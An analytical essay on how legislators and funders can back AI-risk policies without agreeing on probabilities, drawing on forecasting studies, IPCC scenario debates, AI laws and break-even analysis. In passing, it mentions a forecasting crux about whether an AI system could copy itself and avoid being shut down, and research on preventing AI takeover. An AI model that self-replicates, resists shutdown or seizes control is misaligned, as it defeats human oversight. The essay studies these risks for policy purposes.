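People often support the same AI measure for different reasons, and that shared support may end once they have to endorse a probability. Suppose two legislators back an office that tests AI models. One puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent, the other at 0.12 percent. They agree that the office is worth funding if the chance is above 0.05 percent, so both vote for it. They also know that the next vote will be on halting AI training, and that a halt would be justified only if the chance is above 0.5 percent. The first legislator therefore wants the halt, and the second doesn't.

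If the bill has to state the chance of catastrophe, any figure above 0.5 percent supports the halt and any lower figure counts against it. One of the two must then concede a point the bill doesn't cover. If the bill gives no figure, it passes. Stating the number could therefore do more damage than an afternoon of argument, because opponents and allies can cite it in the next decision.

### Agreeing on the measure but not the reasons

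Sunstein (1995) named this kind of bargain in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. People in a legal dispute often agree on the outcome and a narrow explanation for it without agreeing on any deeper principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this promotes social stability and lets people with very different views show each other respect.

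People can also agree on a principle while disagreeing about what it requires. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, gives the example of people who write "freedom of speech" into a constitution but disagree about what it protects. "AI must stay under human control" is a principle of this kind, whereas a duty to test every large model before release is a specific practice that people can agree on.

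Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, brought the idea of incompletely theorised agreements to AI policy. They wanted people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with people who worry about far more capable systems in the future. They recommend such an agreement when a disagreement is unlikely to be resolved soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. For example, both groups might want researchers to be more careful about publishing work that others could misuse, the first because of fraud and disinformation and the second because of the eventual open release of dangerous systems.

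Their historical argument is that divided fields lose influence. Nanotechnology researchers may have missed a chance to shape policy in the early 2000s because of a public quarrel between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. But those scientists also shared a theory of how nuclear deterrence worked and persuaded officials of it, so the treaty is a better example of the value of unity than of leaving theory out.

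Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle because nobody has worked out where the agreement ends. If the testing office tripled in cost with no gain in benefits, its break-even probability would rise from 0.05 to 0.15 percent. The second legislator, whose estimate is 0.12 percent, would withdraw support, and the first would have had no warning.

A quick agreement can also keep two groups from having the argument that would have led both to prefer a different policy. A carelessly worded agreement may cover only a vague principle, such as responsible development, that everyone signs but interprets differently. Stix and Maas consider such an agreement the worst outcome, since it discourages open argument about principles without producing a policy. They advise keeping agreements close to specific, actionable measures.

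They also concede that anyone who recommends such an agreement is judging how urgent AI issues are and how hard the underlying debates are to resolve. An official who expects transformative AI in 2070 could reasonably reply that there is time to have the argument first. Whether to leave timelines out of a policy therefore depends partly on when one expects transformative AI to arrive.

### Do numbers bring forecasters together?

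If experts who stated their probabilities and argued about them ended up agreeing, reopening the dispute would do little harm. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had experts state and debate their probabilities about AI risk.

Its first attempt was the 2022 tournament whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The 169 participants forecast from June to October and had incentives to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting Existential Risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs", with the largest disagreement over AI. Tiredness may have contributed to the lack of convergence, since experts and superforecasters had been working for months by the time they exchanged views, and nobody had to post in the forum.

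The institute followed this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project in which people who disagree try to find out why. The project, reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks, they read, held discussions online and met by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The table gives each group's median answers.

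| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same question, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

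Many of the people who changed their forecasts didn't attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the gap between them didn't come from misunderstanding.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates most. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. But even one of the best cruxes was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a single question probably couldn't close much more, because people who expected its answer to bring them much closer together would already disagree less.

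The numbers did show where the two groups disagreed. Both were almost equally confident that very capable AI would arrive this century. They disagreed about how soon it would then far surpass people, whether it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. If supporters of a bill who think they are divided over timelines wrote down their probabilities, they might find that they are mostly divided over harm. Sarma and colleagues want forecasting to help decision makers tell whether experts differ about facts, models or values.

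The institute recruited these participants because they disagreed strongly, so they may have been unusually unlikely to change their minds. Researchers in other fields report more change. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of the scholars asked said that beliefs had shifted, 24 percent said they hadn't, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

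Neither AI project directly tested the worry about coalitions, because participants did not have to agree on a policy and no comparison group discussed the risk without numbers. The results suggest that a dispute over AI risk may stay unresolved once it is reopened. They give no sign that stating numbers increases disagreement, since both medians in the 2023 project moved slightly towards each other.

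### More recent forecasts

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In a paper of the same name, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert is therefore unsure enough to find many colleagues' forecasts plausible, which a debate between people quoting single dates would hide.

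The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that the same people gave about nine months apart. They rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, so its gap with the experts widened.

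The two groups also gave similar median dates for AGI, 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists. Exchanging numbers probably didn't cause the convergence, because everyone had also watched nine months of rapid AI progress. Progress continued during the survey. Experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, and METR reported 3.1 hours on May 8, before the survey closed.

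Another possibility is to trust whichever forecasters have been more accurate so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the 38 of 172 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6 percent chance and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

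Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the results are little evidence that the experts were also right about extinction. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030, too late for bills under debate now.

Stating a probability reopens the dispute more for some harms than for others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62 percent chance and the median superforecaster 70 percent. California's SB 53 addresses harms of roughly this size. Officials could put a probability on them without causing nearly as deep a split as the one over extinction, though they would still have to persuade the public,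 whose median was 35 percent.

For larger disasters, a view about harm is hard to separate from a view about timelines. The same survey covered an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 1 percent chance by 2050 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 5 percent if it is rapid. Suppose two legislators accept both figures and, for simplicity, consider only slow and rapid progress. If one gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance and the other gives it 80 percent, their overall estimates are 1.8 and 4.2 percent. By writing either figure into a bill, legislators would be taking a side on how fast AI will improve.

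### Climate scenarios without probabilities

Climate scientists have already tried leaving probabilities out. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions over the coming century, based on four stories about population, technology and the economy. It called them all equally valid and gave none a probability. A year later the IPCC combined the scenarios with climate models and projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 degrees Celsius between 1990 and 2100.

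The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that officials needed to know whether 5.8 degrees was a serious prospect or a remote one, and that they would guess if the experts didn't tell them. He showed that the chance of crossing a dangerous level of warming depended on how a reader combined the scenarios and models. For example, treating every value in the range as equally likely gives an 18 percent chance of more than 5 degrees, while treating the range as the middle 95 percent of a bell curve gives about 11 percent.

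Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probabilities of the kind used in natural science don't transfer to social questions. No one can rerun this century and count the results, as a physicist can with an experiment, and emissions depend on what people choose to do. They feared that expert guesses would be mistaken for knowledge and conceal how uncertain the future was.

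Their point about choice is good, because a government that asks how likely high emissions are is asking partly about its own future policy. But it doesn't follow that readers can do without probabilities. Also in 2001, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90 percent chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9 degrees. They had not written the scenarios, but they supplied the missing weights within about a year.

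People had the same argument about the next generation of scenarios. In 2011 researchers described four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a large population, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. It was near the top of the published range for a world without such policy. Many scientists and journalists nevertheless called it "business as usual", which most readers would take to mean the most likely outcome if nothing changed.

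In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers to stop presenting RCP8.5 that way. The pathway required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100 and led to nearly 5 degrees of warming, while the policies then in place pointed to about 3. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, calculating that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of the pathway and that it remained the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match depended heavily on how one counted land-use emissions.

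Other defenders argued that RCP8.5 was useful for testing plans even if it was unlikely, because warming could release more carbon from soils and permafrost than modelers assume. Some economists disputed that it was very unlikely. In 2018 Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus estimated a greater than 35 percent chance that carbon dioxide concentrations would exceed those in RCP8.5, because economic growth might be faster than in the scenario.

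The IPCC eventually gave a verbal estimate. Its 2021 report called the likelihood of such high emissions low, given recent changes in energy. The dispute also reached politics. In May 2025 an executive order by President Trump criticised US agencies for relying on RCP8.5, whose assumptions it called highly unlikely.

By not assigning probabilities, the IPCC therefore postponed the dispute over likelihood and left it to the people who used its scenarios. The delay may still have been worthwhile, since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 without agreeing on the probability of any emissions pathway. Any figure from 2000 would also have needed repeated revision, because China's coal boom first made high emissions look more plausible and cheap solar power later made them look less so. But the scenario developers could have said early on that RCP8.5 was a high-end case and not a central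 forecast, clearly enough that nobody would call it business as usual. That would have required only a rough judgment about likelihood.

### AI laws without a timeline

Recent AI policy gives some support to those who would leave timelines out. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in 2025, and neither requires anyone to accept a date for transformative AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both signed it, though they would be unlikely to agree on much else. Signatories didn't have to say how safe superintelligence would need to be, and they may well disagree about that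 if scientists ever approach a consensus.

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years, and the length of the ban brought AI timelines into the debate. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly that ten years was far too long because AI could change the world fundamentally within two. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene also opposed the ban, arguing that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Other opponents cared mainly about children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of the states. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In this case, an open argument about timelines didn't split the ban's opponents, perhaps because they could oppose it without agreeing on a timeline.

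Leaving out probabilities doesn't always prevent disputes. California's SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill than SB 53, gave no probability of catastrophe. Representative Zoe Lofgren still criticised it in August 2024 for concentrating on hypothetical existential risks and neglecting demonstrable harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main objection was to the threshold, which selected models by their cost and computing power when smaller models might prove just as dangerous, and this objection relied on a judgment about where harm is likely to come from.

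A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict bill, although it also uses computing power to determine which models it covers. People can leave more of their disagreement unstated when a mistake would do them less harm.

A trigger can also create new disagreements. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds, the median answer was 2030. Forecasters who expected early restrictions took Anthropic's recent decision to withhold its Mythos model as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous threshold, while those who expected late ones argued that voluntary restraint made government action less necessary. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute ruled that this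 didn't count, because the models had already been released. OpenAI's proposed capability limit, which still has no number, could easily cause similar disagreements.

Officials have mostly given reasons other than disputes over timelines for delaying AI rules. In August 2025 Colorado's legislators postponed their AI law from February to June 2026 after failing to agree on changes to the duties it imposed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration in February 2025, saying it provided too little practical clarity about global governance and didn't sufficiently address national security.

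Officials did not give disagreement over timelines as their reason in any of these cases. But these are only a few prominent examples, and official reasons may be incomplete. A legislator who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can call a bill premature or too expensive without mentioning a date. In his veto message, Newsom described AI as a technology still in its infancy, which could be a remark about timelines or just an argument for flexible rules. None of these measures required supporters to endorse a probability, so their history can't show how many would have refused.

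## How can a policy state its weights without requiring agreement on them?

Legislators can state in a bill how likely a danger must be to justify a measure without stating how likely they think the danger is. The two legislators who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent and 0.12 percent could both vote for a bill that creates a testing office and describes it as worthwhile if that chance is above 0.05 percent. They can accept that figure without changing their own estimates, and neither can use it to support their side in the later vote on a halt to AI training.

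### Leaving the probabilities until last

Lempert (2014) argues in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* that the trouble with cost-benefit analysis often comes from the order of its steps. Experts usually settle every input first, including the probabilities, and then rank the options. Under deep uncertainty, people who dislike the ranking can attack the forecast, which may be harder to defend than the policy itself.

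Lempert would leave the discussion of probabilities until after the analysis, as the Boston reservoir study did. Analysts first look for the assumptions about facts and values that change the ranking of policies, and the parties then discuss how likely those assumptions are. They may be able to accept the same policy while still disagreeing, much as in Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements.

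This order suits planning bodies that have some discretion. Lempert concedes that it fits less well where a legislature has delegated a decision to an agency and expects one best estimate. Even then, the agency could report the conditions under which it would have decided differently.

### A break-even probability for a port

Lempert's main example is a study of the Port of Los Angeles he did with Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller. The port upgrades each of its terminals every few decades, and during an upgrade it can protect the terminal against another metre or so of sea level rise fairly cheaply. For 500 futures, the researchers compared the cost of this protection with the cost of replacing a flooded terminal early. Protection saved money in about a third of the futures.

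They then searched for the conditions that best separated those futures from the rest, and found three: a rapid rise in sea level beginning soon, a terminal that stays in use for more than 50 years, and a marked increase in storminess. Protection was worthwhile if the chance of all three occurring together was above 7 percent.

They turned to the evidence only after that. Two published expert assessments implied a 14 to 16 percent chance of the sea level condition. If the conditions are independent, the other two would need a joint probability of 44 to 50 percent for the probability of all three to reach 7 percent. (Lempert gives about 67 percent for the joint figure, but that is roughly what each would need separately if they were equally likely.) The port had never kept a terminal in use for so long, and existing research gave little support for such a large increase in storminess. The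 port could therefore reasonably decline to protect that terminal, though protection might have been worthwhile at one of the three other sites in the study.

A port manager can use the 7 percent figure without a full climate forecast, but the figure still depends on probability weights. To calculate it, the researchers treated all the futures that met the three conditions as equally likely, and did the same for those that didn't. A manager who thought the most destructive floods were less likely than the milder ones would need a higher threshold. A break-even probability for "AI catastrophe" has the same weakness if the term covers both a disaster that kills 1,000 people and one that kills everyone.

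### A map of which policy wins

When people disagree about two probabilities, analysts can plot one against the other and mark the best policy at each point. Robalino and Lempert (2000) did this in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, comparing a carbon tax with the same tax plus subsidies for low-emission technology. Subsidies can pay for themselves if early buyers help later ones by lowering prices or showing that the technology works. People disagreed about how large those benefits were and how much damage climate change would do.

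The researchers simulated an economy whose producers choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience. They ran it at three levels of climate damage and six levels of an index that measures how far the economy departs from textbook assumptions, which leave out most of the benefits to later buyers. They assigned a probability to the textbook economy and split the rest equally among the other five levels. They did the same for the lowest level of damage, splitting the rest equally between the other two. They varied both probabilities from 0 to 1 and marked which policy led to the higher expected GDP at each combination.

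The tax alone does best for people who are confident of both a textbook economy and low damage. As Mogensen and Thorstad read the map, the combined policy does best when a non-textbook economy and high damage are both at least moderately likely. Robalino and Lempert estimate that, to prefer the combined policy, policymakers need only about a one in three chance that the benefits to later buyers are important. They also used a computer to search roughly 5,000 other futures for counterexamples and found a few kinds, such as economies in which buyers learn nothing from each other. In some futures, the results varied too much to tell which policy was better.

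Two people who see that they are on the same side of the boundary can stop arguing about the exact probabilities. But they need to know what the axes measure, and Robalino and Lempert acknowledge that they cannot relate every part of their index to the real economy. They also divide the remainder so that a slight departure from the textbook gets the same weight as an extreme one. The study's caption and text describe the axes inconsistently, and someone who combined the two would conclude that the tax alone does best where it was weakest in the simulations.

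A short table can show how the choice between heavy action, moderate action and waiting depends on the chances of different arrival times. The reader picks a row by the chance of arrival that is neither early nor late, then looks up the chance of early arrival in that row.

| Chance of middling arrival | Waiting is best | Moderate action is best | Heavy action is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Below 20% | 20–43% | Above 43% |
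| 10% | Below 14% | 14–41% | Above 41% |
| 20% | Below 8% | 8–40% | Above 40% |
| 30% | Below 2% | 2–39% | Above 39% |
| 40% | Never | Below 37% | Above 37% |
| 60% | Never | Below 34% | Above 34% |

Someone tempted to wait badly needs a view about middling arrival, but someone choosing between moderate and heavy action hardly needs one, because the boundary between those two options moves by only nine percentage points.

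Showing which policy is best under different assumptions doesn't help people who reject the values behind the calculations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates when to launch superintelligent AI under many different assumptions and finds that even a high risk of catastrophe is often worth accepting. The calculations count only the interests of people who already exist. A reader who also cares about future generations can't correct for that by choosing a different probability.

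### A range of probabilities

If officials can't agree on where they are on the map, they can publish a range and list the policies that are best somewhere within it. With the chance of middling arrival fixed at 30 percent, the results are:

| Range for early arrival | Policies that are best somewhere in the range |
|---|---|
| 5–35% | Moderate action |
| 10–50% | Moderate and heavy action |
| 0–70% | All three |

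The narrowest range settles the choice, and the middle one at least rules out waiting. The widest rules out nothing. Mogensen and Thorstad raise this problem for a rule that permits any policy that is best under some probabilities the evidence allows. They suggest that in the climate study the rule would probably permit a tax, a subsidy or both. That seems too pessimistic about this case, because Robalino and Lempert found no future in which subsidies alone were a viable response.

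Officials also make a judgment when they choose where the range ends. If they raise the top of the first range from 35 to 40 percent, they must add heavy action to the list. Someone who thinks early arrival is 45 percent likely can reasonably ask why the range stops at 35. According to Sarma and colleagues, optimistic and pessimistic AI forecasts have been converging. An honest range may therefore be narrower now, though forecasters can converge on the wrong answer.

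Lempert describes an experiment that compared two decision aids. One ranked the options by a best estimate, and the other displayed their expected value across the whole range of plausible probabilities. Participants preferred the second, which is some evidence that people can tolerate a range, but it doesn't show that the second aid leads to better decisions.

### Dividing effort among timelines

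A government may have to choose one policy, but a funder can pay for several kinds of work at once. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates safety measures that a developer could apply at any time from basic research that might take many years. It calls a wide range of timelines plausible, including very capable AI before 2030, and concludes that developers need the measures they could apply at any time to be ready in case timelines are short. This is a reason to fund some of each kind of work, but it doesn't establish how to divide the money between them.

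The philosopher Toby Ord makes a fuller case for dividing effort in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. Because experts disagree so much, Ord thinks most people should have a broad distribution over timelines rather than short or long ones. His own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now.

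Even forecasters known for short timelines are less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord calculates that Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later still. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would ignore the other 65 percent of the distribution.

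A broad distribution over arrival dates, unlike a wide range of probabilities, still gives a definite chance for any given period. Ord is unsure when transformative AI will arrive, but he puts the chance that it arrives within five years at about one in five. Someone with such a distribution can find a single point on the map and choose a policy, which isn't possible for someone who will say only that the chance is between 0 and 70 percent.

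Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it more attention than its probability alone would warrant, because the world is least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments hedge too little. People who already work on AI safety may hedge too much and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. For example, a book needs about five years to have an effect, but a one in five chance that AI arrives first reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

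### The argument about leverage

Ord's calculation for the book is correct, but whether to write it depends on how it compares with other uses of the author's time. Suppose the book would be worth 10 if it came out in time and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If a shorter report, finished this year, would be worth 7 whenever AI arrived, the author should write the book. But if the report would do twice as much good when AI comes early, its expected value is 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 7 = 8.4, and the author should write the report, even though the probabilities are the same. Ord accepts that early work has this kind of advantage because few people are doing it yet, and that the advantage can be larger than the risk of being too late.

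In the discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that this advantage, usually called leverage, should lead most people to focus on short timelines. If AI comes soon, fewer people will be working on the problem, the risk will be higher, and the world will have changed less, so it will be easier to plan for. Greenblatt also thinks that work aimed at short timelines remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes soon. Part of the disagreement is about dates, since Greenblatt gives a 50 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

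Other commenters dispute the distribution itself. One thinks it is too broad. Another points out that Ord's examples of transformative AI could arrive years apart, since they include both AI able to take over the world and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A funder who publishes a portfolio therefore has to define the event as well as state its probability.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) treats leverage and likelihood separately. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so two of the note's authors each estimated how good a future without a takeover would be, depending on when AI fully automates AI research. One estimated that it would be 29 percent better if this happens by 2035 than if it happens by 2027, and the other estimated 54 percent. Leaving likelihood aside, someone should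 therefore focus on 2027 only if their work would reduce the risk of takeover by at least 29 or 54 percent more in that case, depending on which estimate they use. If 2027 is also half as likely as 2035, the first author's estimate implies that the work must reduce the risk about 2.6 times as much in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case.

The authors published their inputs, so readers can check them. For 2045, the first author's four probabilities multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note, and correcting this lowers one of the published switching points from 93 to about 75 percent. The authors admit that they might have ranked the options differently on another day. They tentatively advise researchers who can start now to focus on short timelines, and funders to focus nearer to 2035, because large sums take time to spend well. A researcher and a funder with the same timelines should therefore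 divide their effort differently.

### What a portfolio's shares reveal

To see how probability and leverage combine, suppose that each doubling of the money spent on a timeline adds the same amount of benefit if that timeline turns out to be right. Leverage is the size of that amount. The best share of the budget for each timeline is then:

share = (probability × leverage) / (total of probability × leverage for all timelines)

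An even split between early and late arrival makes sense for a funder who thinks them equally likely and equally open to influence. It also makes sense for a funder who gives early arrival a 20 percent chance but thinks money does four times as much good in that case, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1.

The shares also depend on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose early arrival has a 60 percent chance and leverage is equal. Under the doubling rule, 60 percent of the budget should go to early arrival. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, the share is 69 percent, and if returns don't diminish, it is 100 percent.

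Greenblatt's point about useful leftovers can change the result even more. The odds could again be even, with equal leverage and the doubling rule, but if AI comes late, each dollar aimed at early arrival might still do half as much good as a dollar aimed at late arrival. In that case, the best portfolio puts everything into early arrival. An outsider who read that portfolio as a forecast would think the funder was certain of short timelines, even though the funder thinks the odds are even. A funder who wants to disclose the judgments behind a portfolio needs to publish the probabilities, the leverage and the assumed returns as well as the shares.

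### A specimen disclosure

Suppose the government in the earlier example has chosen moderate action. It could publish the following statement with its loss table. The details, like the losses, are invented.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Decision | Moderate action, with a review after two years. |
| Options | Heavy action, moderate action and waiting. Officials left out light action because, whatever the probabilities, moderate action or waiting has a lower expected loss. They left out a halt to AI training because the government has no legal power to impose one. |
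| Futures | Transformative AI arrives by 2030 (early), between 2031 and 2040 (middling), or later or never (late). Officials left out a future in which safety rules keep defensive tools from hospitals and banks, because the draft rules exempt those tools. |
| Acceptance limit | A loss of $25 billion, the most the government could cover from its reserves. Moderate action exceeds this by $35 billion if AI arrives early. With a limit of $40 billion, heavy action would be acceptable in all three futures and moderate action in only two. |
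| Switching probabilities | If middling arrival has a 30 percent chance, moderate action has the lowest expected loss when the chance of early arrival is between 2 and 39 percent. Below that, waiting is better, and above it, heavy action is. A table for other chances of middling arrival is attached. |
| Sensitivity to cost | If moderate action costs $5 billion more than planned in every future, the range narrows to between 12 and 24 percent. |
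| Who set the figures | An outside panel chose the futures, government economists estimated the losses, and the finance minister set the limit. One member of the panel thought the losses from early arrival were too low. |
| Evidence that would prompt a revision | AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own; costs $5 billion above plan; or new evidence about how much harm early preparation prevents. |

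The statement includes no probability of early arrival. A legislator who puts that probability at 10 percent and one who puts it at 20 percent can both support the policy, although the first should prefer waiting if costs overrun by $5 billion. A legislator who puts it at 50 percent can see that heavy action would be better by that estimate, and can press for it without guessing what the officials believed.

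The acceptance limit is the weakest part of the statement, because a higher limit would have favoured heavy action. Critics can ask whether the reserves determined the limit or whether the minister set it knowing which policy it would select.

### How these methods can fail

A switching probability is only as reliable as the costs used to calculate it. If moderate action costs $10 billion more than planned in every future, it is no longer the best policy for anyone who gives middling arrival a 30 percent chance. They should wait if they think early arrival is less than about 17 percent likely, and otherwise choose heavy action. An overrun of that size would not be unusual for a government programme, and it would invalidate the range "between 2 and 39 percent". Officials should therefore publish the switching probabilities for low, high and best-estimate costs. If the preferred policy is best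 only when costs stay close to the estimate, the debate should be about costs rather than timelines.

A range of probabilities can be too wide to rule out any policy. Officials then need another rule to choose between policies, and they can easily attribute the choice to the range by mistake. If they choose heavy action because its highest expected loss across the range is lower than any other policy's, they should say that they chose it by this cautious rule. It would also help to publish the one question whose answer would narrow the choice, such as whether the probability of early arrival is above or below 39 percent.

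The most serious failure occurs when officials choose a policy first and then adjust the figures to support it. Suppose an official wants heavy action, but most legislators put the chance of early arrival at about 30 percent, which favours moderate action. The official can raise the estimated loss from moderate action if AI arrives early from $60 billion to $80 billion. This lowers the switching probability from 39 to about 25 percent, so heavy action now looks best to the same legislators. Nobody can check the new estimate unless AI does arrive early. Similarly, a funder who already spends 70 percent of a budget on early arrival can justify that share by claiming a 70 percent chance of early arrival, or by claiming even odds and a little over twice the leverage.

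Starting from a policy and working out what would justify it is legitimate. Robalino and Lempert describe their own method as proceeding backwards. This approach becomes misleading when officials present the resulting probability as if they had estimated it independently.

Leaving probabilities until last can make this easier. Lempert sees an advantage in the delay because the port's staff could examine their exposure to extreme flooding before deciding whether to take it seriously. But by the time people are asked for probabilities, they know which answer will help their side. The port study avoided much of this problem by using sea level assessments that other experts had already published. For AI, a government could collect sealed estimates from a panel before anyone calculates the switching points, then open them afterwards.

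Estimates of losses need a similar safeguard, since they can be adjusted just as easily. Economists could register them before seeing how they affect the ranking and publish any later changes with reasons. Auditors could check that a ministry uses the same estimates in every decision about the same danger.
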